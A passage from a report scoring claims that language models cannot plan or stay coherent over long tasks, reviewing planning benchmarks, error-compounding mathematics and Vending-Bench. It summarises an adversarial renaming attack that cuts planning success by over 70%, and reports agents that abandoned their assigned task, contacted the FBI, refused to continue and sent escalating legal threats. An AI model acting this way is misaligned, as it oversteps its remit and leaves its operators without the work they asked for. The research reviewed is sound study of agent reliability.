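When the researchers changed the names but kept the same prompt, GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600 with misleading words and none with random strings. Its best result with misleading words under any prompt was 54, when the worked example also showed the state of the blocks after every action. The 26 in the table of readings above came from a prompt that didn't show those states. The human volunteers saw only the ordinary version, so the study doesn't show how much changing the names would hurt people's performance.

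In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report giving GPT-4 a dictionary for translating the obfuscated words back into blocks. Language models are good at translation, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so a system able to combine the two abilities should have done nearly as well with the dictionary. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the obfuscated problems. This is some of the best evidence for Kambhampati's account of the models of that time, because unfamiliar vocabulary could no longer explain the failure. However, GPT-4 might have done better if the prompt had made it write out the translated problem first.

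### Whether models can correct their own plans

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that a model that checked its own plans did worse than one with an outside validator. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) studied self-criticism more thoroughly, using GPT-4. The model proposed an answer, criticised it in response to a separate prompt, and was given the criticism before trying again, for up to fifteen rounds.

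When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its score on obfuscated problems fell from 4% to 0% because it rejected nearly every plan. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. Self-checking also made it worse at colouring maps and at an arithmetic puzzle, but raised its score on ordinary Blocks World problems from 40% to 55%. Kambhampati's summary that self-checking makes performance worse was therefore too sweeping even for GPT-4.

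The Blocks World score reached 87% when a validator replaced the self-criticism. Most of that gain came from having more guesses. GPT-4 still scored 72% when Stechly and colleagues gave it no feedback, asked it each question 25 times and used the validator to pick out any correct answer.

The finding did not hold when Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), using models from October 2024 without reasoning training. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro sixteen solved examples and had it vote five times on whether each plan was correct.

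| Model and names | No checking | Model checks itself | Validator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| GPT-4, obfuscated | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, obfuscated | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

On these problems, Gemini's checks of its own plans were almost as useful as the validator's. Self-checking also raised the scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 68% to 89.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 42.8% to 64.2%.

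Most of the difference came from the wording of the prompt. The full prompt told the model to take each action in order, look up its preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. On somewhat larger problems, this raised Gemini's score from about 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the rules and the step-by-step instructions and just asked the model to verify the plan, the final score was 57.5%. The short prompt clearly under-elicited Gemini's ability, and an experimenter who tried only that prompt would have concluded that Gemini could not correct itself. This doesn't show that GPT-4 had the same hidden ability in 2023, since nobody ran the full prompt on it. Bohnet and colleagues also found little or no improvement in a small model, Gemma 2, which suggests that the ability depends partly on the model.

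### The first reasoning model

Within a week of o1-preview's release in September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on PlanBench. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those whose terms were replaced with misleading words, and 37.3% of those whose terms were replaced with random strings. Earlier models had scored zero or close to it on the altered problems. Valmeekam and colleagues called the result "a quantum improvement" but added that o1 was "still far from saturating" the benchmark.

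The researchers had good reasons for their reservation. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, o1 solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary names. They also gave it 100 problems that had no solution because their goals contradicted each other. It correctly labelled 27 of them impossible but produced a full plan for 54. With random names, it also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

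o1 was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues spent nearly $1,900 in less than a week. A conventional planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. But the researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited how much the o1 preview could reason, in which case the scores understated what the full model could do.

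A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added results from Logistics, where o1 solved 94% of 200 problems and 52% of the obfuscated ones. Kambhampati co-wrote both papers, which modify his account. They describe o1 as an approximate reasoner and a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", that is better than a language model at proposing plans but still needs an outside checker. So by October 2024 his group no longer held that retrieval explained the best available systems.

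### The comparison with conventional planners

PlanBench's main problems are small, and its designers built them for weak models. The 360 problems in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues get much larger, with up to 477 blocks in Blocks World and up to 470 passengers in a domain about lifts. Each model got the rules in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, a short checklist of common mistakes, and one attempt at each problem.

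The first results appeared in 2025. GPT-5 was the strongest model, and a planner called LAMA was included for comparison. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain. LAMA's scores are the same when the names in the problems are replaced with random ones.

| Domain | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
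| Childsnack | Serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on another planet | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Gather spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
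| Transport | Deliver packages with a fleet of vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | | 204 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 drew level overall because it was far ahead in two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. A likely reason is that picking up every spanner on the way to the gate always works in Spanner. A model that finds this simple rule only has to write out the steps, while a planner that relies on general-purpose search can waste a lot of time. Blocks World has such a rule too if any valid plan will do, since the planner can put every block on the table and rebuild the towers from the bottom. So a very long valid plan may show careful bookkeeping more than search. Following a general rule for hundreds of steps without error is still planning as Kambhampati defined it, and it is hard to call retrieval, since no text contains the plan for that arrangement of blocks.

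Sokoban is a better test of search, because one wrong push can trap a box in a corner for good and no simple rule avoids that. GPT-5 solved a third of the Sokoban problems, while LAMA solved nearly half. But search can't fully explain where planners do better. In Miconic, the task is to carry passengers in a lift, which takes little search if the route need not be short, yet LAMA solved all 45 problems and GPT-5 solved 35.

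By the 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 problems ahead of the best conventional planner when the problems used ordinary names and three behind when they used random ones. Both margins are small enough that another set of 360 problems could reverse them, so the two are comparable and neither is clearly better. The planners remained ahead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and in Transport when the names were ordinary.

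The 2025 tests also bear on the retrieval argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random names than with ordinary ones in four of the eight domains. In Blocks World, it solved 21 problems with ordinary names and 28 with random ones. Some of this is probably luck, since it had a single attempt at each problem, but a system that relied on familiar words should not gain from losing them. Gemini also used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated problems it solved, as one would expect if it was working them out. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from the same year, scored nearly the same as Gemini on ordinary problems but depended much more on familiar words, as Kambhampati would predict. It solved 19 Blocks World problems with ordinary names and 3 with random ones, and its total fell from 157 to 93.

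Corrêa and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models can replace planners. They counted any valid plan as a success, however long, and they call the models orders of magnitude less efficient than planners. The planner LAMA ran on one processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more of memory on specialised chips. The gap in cost has narrowed, however. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents for each of 720 attempts. A year earlier, o1-preview had cost 42 cents per problem on much easier problems.

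These problems also have a single agent that knows every relevant fact, and its actions always work as described. The flight booking at the start of this report is less predictable, and an agent that scores well in Sokoban may still fail when a fare changes halfway through. But Kambhampati himself chose problems of the predictable kind, so they are the right ones for testing his claim.

### Evidence on the other side

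A benchmark from IBM seems to contradict these results. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2026) break planning into the questions a planner has to answer along the way, such as which actions are possible in a given state. With a few exceptions, the models they tested scored below 65%. They conclude that models lack even the basic ability to identify which actions are possible, and that current frontier language models and reasoning models have a long way to go. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main conferences, accepted the paper for 2026.

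The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. According to a summary of *ACPBench Hard* on the site Paper Notes, the strongest of the fifteen models tested was o1-preview, which scored no more than 66% on half of the eight types of question. Kokel and colleagues use GPT-4o, which is even older, for their breakdown by domain. Testing these models made sense when the first version of the paper appeared in March 2025. By February 2026, the date of the revised version, o1-preview was seventeen months old and no longer at the frontier.

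A model could also write valid plans and still do poorly on this benchmark, because the questions ask for more than a valid plan requires. One question asks for every possible action at a given step, but a plan needs only one useful action, so a model can fail by leaving out an action it would never have used. Another asks for the next action towards the goal. Answering it correctly at every step would produce a shortest plan, which is a higher standard than the one Corrêa and colleagues applied. The benchmark can't support a verdict on the best models of late 2026 until someone runs it on them.

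*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, November 2026) gives stronger evidence that the names used in a planning problem still matter. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail, rewarding it whenever a target model's plan failed and adding a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. These names reduced planning success by over 70%, even on fairly easy problems and with scaffolds built for planning. The rules were still complete, so a conventional planner would have done as well as before. From the target models' written reasoning, Obadinma and Zhu judged that the models often understood the renamed domain but reasoned less well in it and corrected themselves less.

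The models named in that paper, which include OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, date from 2025, and R1 was already fragile under plain random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro might hold up better. Searching for the worst possible names also tests resistance to deliberate attack, which a test with random names does not. The results show that reliable planning with names disguised in one way doesn't prove that a model ignores names altogether. They also give a practical reason for care wherever an outsider can choose the names that an agent reads.

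### Verdicts

The claim that language models did not plan was true when critics made it about the systems of 2022 to 2024, although by mid-2024 a few models were solving more than half of the smallest Blocks World problems with ordinary names. The best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. None of these models reached 5% on the same tests when the names were obfuscated. The claim stopped being true of the best available system in September 2024, with the release of o1-preview, but o1 still failed on most of the larger problems.

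The claim that language models cannot plan is *refuted*. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two-thirds of a hard set of new problems without tools, and nearly as many when the names were removed. This report counts reasoning models as language models, so the result applies to the claim, though Kambhampati could reply that the claim doesn't cover large reasoning models like Gemini, a distinction his group drew before these results existed. The related claim that models cannot improve their plans by checking them is also *refuted*, and that reply would not apply to it because the evidence comes from models without reasoning training.

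The claim that language models cannot plan with guarantees still holds. A conventional planner's guarantee comes from the way the program works, so it covers problems that nobody has tried yet. A language model's reliability can only be judged from its past results. Running a validator afterwards will catch an invalid plan, but the assurance then comes from the validator, which can't help when the model misses a valid plan or fails to recognize that none exists. The conventional planner's guarantee of finding a plan assumes unlimited time and memory, which limits its practical value. In the 2026 comparison, the best conventional planner left 126 of the 360 problems unsolved with half an hour for each.

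## The claim that small errors must accumulate into failure

A model with a perfect plan still has to carry it out, one token or action after another. LeCun argued that language models must fail at this stage, however good they are at each step. He pictures all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers making up a small part of it. Let e be the probability that the next token takes the model out of the correct part. If e is the same at every token, errors are independent of one another, and the model can never get back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

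P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun presented the argument at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide where he called autoregressive language models doomed. Autoregressive models generate their output token by token, as nearly all language models do. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese web page, reproduces posts in which he explained the slide. He wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would have to make language models non-autoregressive while preserving their fluency. The "major redesign" on his Harvard slide therefore had a fairly definite meaning, so the claim is easier to score than it would be from the slide alone.

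The same formula applies to an agent if n counts actions.

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a fifty-step flight booking only 61% of the time.

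Agents could do even worse than this, because a language model learns to continue text that people wrote, and people seldom make the mistakes that a model makes. After a mistake, the text so far looks less like anything in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be less reliable. Roboticists met the same problem in machines that learn by copying an expert. Once the machine drifts slightly off the expert's path, it has no example to follow.

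### The same formula in reverse

Solving the formula for length gives the number of steps at which success falls to one half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows, using LeCun's own assumptions, that halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the number of steps it can complete at a given success rate. An agent that completes 64-step tasks half the time gets 98.9% of steps right, and it needs only 99.5% to do the same with 128 steps. On a test of single steps, that gain of about half a percentage point would look as if progress were running out.

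Checking has a similar effect. If a program catches and repairs nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. Another method is to run every step three times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three runs are wrong, which happens with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.0003 when e = 0.01

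That is an error rate of about 0.03%. With three times the computation, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. This assumes that the three runs fail independently, but a model that misreads a question once may well misread it every time.

The exponential curve alone is therefore weak grounds for pessimism. The formula implies failure at a given length only if nobody can make e small enough at an acceptable cost, and LeCun's slide contains no argument that this is impossible.

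### The premises

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and permanent.

People most often dispute the assumption that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. But the argument doesn't need it. Let eₜ be the chance of going wrong at step t, given that every earlier step was right. The chance of a fully correct answer is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), whether or not the errors are related. As the answer gets longer, this product shrinks towards zero if eₜ stays above some fixed positive level, but it need not if eₜ keeps falling. With eₜ = 0.01/t², for example,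 the chance of success never drops below 98%, however long the answer. A long proof might be a little like this if the hard idea comes early and the rest is routine.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters much more. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system can go off track and recover. If it goes off track with probability a at each step and recovers with probability b, the chance that it is on track settles at b/(a + b). With a at 1% and b at 20%, that is about 95%, whether the job takes a thousand steps or a million. Miranda suggests fitting both models to real success rates but reports no results.

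Some errors are permanent. The agent booking a flight can correct the wrong Friday until it buys a nonrefundable ticket. If one error in twenty is permanent and the agent corrects the rest, its chance of success still declines exponentially with the length of the task, but at a twentieth of the rate. An agent with a 1% error rate per step would then have a 50% chance of completing a task of almost 1,400 steps.

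LeCun's tree can contain any number of correct answers, although people sometimes object that he assumes a single path to success. It is harder to decide when a model has left the correct part of the tree. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, then notices the slip and corrects it to 102. If the slip took the model out of the correct part, the model got back in, so errors are not permanent. If it didn't, then e counts only the mistakes that a model never corrects, which are rarer than the mistakes a reader can see. The formula can still hold on this second reading, but then nobody can estimate e by counting wrong tokens.

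### An experiment with running sums

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, without testing whether they can make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan, and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed.

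The main test used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, which had to answer immediately without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first turn, so the error rate was rising as the task went on.

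The models might have done worse because the text was getting longer or because it contained their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models without reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers grew, their accuracy fell, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This is close to a point that LeCun's critics and supporters had both argued about in theory. Errors are not independent, and for these models the dependence makes accuracy lower than (1 − e)ⁿ. Larger models coped better with long text but were no less prone to copy their own mistakes.

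The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The first is that reasoning training rewards correct results, which may make models less likely to continue a text in the style it began. The second is that the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when they worked on a new one. Models without reasoning also improved when the scaffold showed them only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. That remedy suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but would be risky in a task where an early condition still applies.

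Telling the models to check themselves worked less well. Gemma 3 models that recalculated the whole sum at every turn did better at first, then filled their context windows and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

In another experiment, each model received a list of words all at once and had to return the total. Without written reasoning, no model could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100. The table shows the longest list that each of several reasoning models got right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the error rate per step that would produce that result if the rate were constant.

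| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |

GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that generating text one token at a time must fail over long outputs. Writing out 2,176 additions takes many thousands of tokens, and at an error rate of 1% per token, such an answer would essentially never be correct. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

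Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, because there is one right next step and the dictionary never changes. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that similar behaviour appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through useless results. These percentages are rough because they depend on the researchers' reading of other people's notes, but they suggest that the effect isn't limited to addition.

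### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on progressively larger puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, and supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues saw this failure as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning, and many readers took it as proof that the reasoning was fake.

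The formula explains some of the collapse. The number of moves doubles with each disk, so a model with a constant error rate of 0.1% per move would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A graph of the success rate against the number of disks would show a steep drop, even though the model is equally good at every move.

Alex Lawsen published a reply that listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. In it, Lawsen pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that a full list of moves for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen also showed that models that failed to list the moves could write a short program to generate them. Sinha and colleagues add that the models must have known the correct method, because they followed it for many moves before making a mistake, and on this view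 Apple's tests measured execution rather than reasoning.

The replies are right about what the models understood, but they don't show that a model can reliably write out a thousand moves by itself. This hardly matters for an agent that may use tools, because it can write and run a program to produce the moves, leaving only a few steps where it could make a mistake instead of a thousand. LeCun's formula treats n as fixed by the task, but a competent agent has some choice about how many error-prone steps it takes.

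### A million steps

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve a Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to the model covered one move and included only the solution method and the current position, so that earlier mistakes or a long history could not mislead it. For every move, they sampled answers until one led all the others by a set number of votes. They also discarded suspicious replies, such as badly formatted ones.

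Voting until one answer leads is far more powerful than a fixed vote of three. Suppose that each reply is wrong with probability e, that the replies are independent, and that all the wrong ones agree, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer gets ahead by k votes first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)ᵏ)

With e at 1% and a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, and the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves without an error is 34%. With a lead of four, that chance rises to 99%, at an average of about four calls per move. As long as the errors are independent, each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per move by 99, so a large gain in reliability takes few extra calls.

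In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) call the Tower of Hanoi result a major breakthrough, but they tried much the same voting method on Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of n pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. The chance of error had been low on every move in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, the model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. It also tended to give the same wrong answer, so extra votes reinforced the mistake instead of correcting it.

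A constant error rate cannot explain one of their results. With one call per move and voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with sixteen pieces a side, which takes 288 moves, in 96% of runs. It never solved the fifteen-piece version, which takes only 255 moves, because that version happened to contain positions the model consistently misjudged. Different models got stuck at different positions, so Pushkin and Abbé suspect that combining models would help.

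Their remedy was to restore some of the context that Meyerson and colleagues had removed. Isolating each step protects a model from its past errors but also keeps it from correcting them. When the votes on a move disagreed, they asked the model to work out the next eight moves as well, starting from the current position or the one before it. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice and revise it. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved the fifteen-piece puzzle every time, and the weaker o4-mini solved the thirteen-piece version in 76% of runs, up from none.

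Both puzzles suit this treatment unusually well because the researchers supplied the method, the position fits in a few lines, and the task divides naturally into moves. By contrast, nobody can split a task like "find out why our customers are leaving" into a million separate questions in advance. The million-step run shows that accumulated error doesn't set an upper limit on what a system built from language models can do, but not that an ordinary agent can work for a million steps.

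### Half-lives

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same mathematics to whole tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task an agent can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Ord's suggestion was that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. If an agent completes tasks of length h half the time, its success rate on tasks of length t is

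S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The model is attractive because it uses a single number, the half-life h, to predict which task lengths an agent can handle with high reliability. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as h, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of one hour would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds. If Ord is right, an agent can do well on a benchmark long before it is reliable enough to do important work unsupervised.

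The constant-hazard model fits only approximately. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 were about an hour at 50% success and about a quarter of an hour at 80%, while a constant hazard predicts nineteen minutes at 80%. That gap is small, and both figures come from a curve that METR fitted to its results. The results of the experiments described above depart further from a constant hazard. Sinha and colleagues found that, for models without reasoning, the hazard rises within a single task. Pushkin and Abbé found that it is nearly zero on most moves and extremely high on a few.

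Averages over many tasks can also depart from the curve when an agent is much better at some kinds of task than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It completes 47% of one-hour tasks, nearly all of them the kind it is good at. Ord's formula then predicts 22% for two-hour tasks, but the agent would actually complete 44%. A constant hazard is a reasonable first guess for work of a uniform kind, but a poor basis for extrapolating from the success rate at one task length to much longer tasks or to very high reliability, where people would most like to use agents.

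### The argument from computational complexity

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue from limits on computation rather than from probability. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, roughly in proportion to the square of the length of its input, and some problems provably need more. The paper concludes that a language model cannot reliably solve such problems and that an agent cannot reliably check solutions to them. LeCun made a similar argument on another slide at Harvard, giving the constant number of computational steps between input and output as a reason for language models' weakness.

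The premise is right, and Sinha and colleagues have evidence for it. In principle, a transformer could learn to add a list of numbers in a single pass, but it probably couldn't multiply a long enough chain of matrices (small grids of numbers) that way. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the running sum with such a chain, models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply many more with it.

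That improvement is also the main reply to the argument, since a model that writes out its reasoning is no longer limited to a single pass. Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply and answer that each token still involves the same limited work, and that there are too few reasoning tokens for hard problems. This is true for sufficiently hard problems, but the limit is then the total amount of computation allowed, which equally limits a person with a pencil or a conventional program with half an hour to run. An agent can also hand the heavy computation to a program. The argument correctly implies that no agent can solve or check everything, but it gives no reason to think that booking flights or fixing software is among the tasks agents can't do.

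### LeCun's position since

LeCun was still showing the formula in September 2025, but he has since tended to make his case in other ways. In an early 2026 conversation (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*), he named three limitations of language models, and accumulating errors was not one of them. He said that training a system to predict every detail fails for noisy physical data, that language models lack a world model to plan with, and that experts cannot supply answers to an endless range of questions. In a debate with the Google researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he accepted that token prediction works for language, because a dictionary contains a finite number of words, but argued that it fails for video, which has too many possible futures to list.

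He has also made a distinction that affects how to score his claim. He told Manyika that a "pure LLM" does no search, but that some systems reason by generating many candidate answers and using a separate network to pick the best. He no longer considers these pure language models. He is more critical of written reasoning, which, according to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he called "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems to basically approach reasoning". Calling a method inefficient is a much milder criticism than saying it must fail. It also fits the evidence from planning, where language models matched conventional planners but used far more computation.

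He is just as critical of language models in general. In January 2026 he warned in the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", as NYU Courant (2026) noted. At the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his argument that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. By his estimate, the largest models train on about 100 terabytes of text, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes. His Harvard slides had estimated that the child took in fifty times as much as the model. He concludes that AI has to learn from the world itself, which his company's world models are meant to do.

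This newer argument is about what a model can learn from text. It could still be right even if language models never made mistakes in long outputs, so it should be scored as a separate claim.

### Verdicts

It is still mathematically true that a system whose error rate stays above some fixed level, and which can never recover from its errors, will fail on long enough tasks. LeCun's remark that training cannot eliminate errors entirely also still holds, since even GPT-5 got some of its long sums wrong.

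The premises are *refuted* as a description of language models in general. The error rate is not constant, because it rises with past mistakes in models without reasoning and jumps at particular hard steps in models with reasoning. For the same reasons, errors are not independent. They are also not always permanent, since the models in the previous section corrected their own plans. Only the first two failures give LeCun's argument any support, because dependence between errors can make long tasks harder than his formula implies. An agent whose actions cannot be undone still faces something close to the problem he described.

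The conclusion that autoregressive models are doomed, meaning that only a non-autoregressive design could make long outputs reliable, is *refuted*. DeepSeek-V3 could not add four numbers from the dictionary when it answered immediately. After reasoning training, R1 could add over a hundred while still generating one token after another, and GPT-5 could add more than two thousand. LeCun could fairly exclude the million-step run because a voting system produced it, but R1 has no separate network choosing among its answers.

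If "doomed" means that language models will never lead to human-level intelligence, the claim is *unscoreable* as it stands. LeCun gives no test for human-level intelligence, and he could attribute almost any success to systems that are "no longer pure LLMs".

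## The claim that agents lose coherence over long tasks

An agent can get nearly every step right and still lose track of the overall task. People who ran Auto-GPT in the spring of 2023 saw this often. It would repeat a search it had already done, write a new plan instead of carrying out the old one, or pursue a side issue until the user stopped paying for the run. The evidence from that time is mostly anecdotal, but the causes are fairly clear. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so a few web pages were enough to push out the earlier steps, and the scaffold could not reliably detect when a sub-task was finished.

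The serious version of the claim is that coherence is a separate ability from skill at single steps, so a model could improve on every short test and still fail at a long job. Backlund and Petersson, of the company Andon Labs, give two reasons to suspect this in *Vending-Bench* (2025). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated in 2024 that long-term coherence was the missing ability, and METR had found that language models gain much less than people do from extra time on a task. But METR's tasks were hard research problems, so their difficulty, as well as their length, may explain that result. Backlund and Petersson wanted a job in which every step was easy and only the length was a challenge.

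### The vending machine

The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, and instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a worker on site, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a simple economic model calculates each day's sales from prices, the weekday and the weather. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, typically about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

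Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person did the same job for five hours through a chat window.

| Agent | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run of 67 days) | $844 | $844 | Did not stop | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
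| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |

Sonnet beat the human on average, but only three of its five runs made money, and in at least one it sold nothing. With only one human run, there is no way to measure how much people's results vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however many times they tried.

Most of the breakdowns began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's email, and told the sub-agent to restock. The goods arrived later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have tried again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept being charged, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it replied, "The business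 is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter."

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, too early, and then sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary sentences, which the scaffold could not execute, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It gave up early on, then noticed the date on an old delivery email hundreds of messages later and began selling again.

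Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents broke down because their memory filled up. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus anything it chose to look up in three kinds of saved notes. If the length of the text caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped at about the time the memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the memory filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory.

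The paper's abstract concludes that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits, which is a little too strong, because nine averages are very few for a correlation. An agent also starts to lose old messages only once its memory is full, so the damage might show up weeks later. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled. The transcripts are better evidence for the abstract's conclusion, because in them the agent usually had the relevant email in front of it and misread it.

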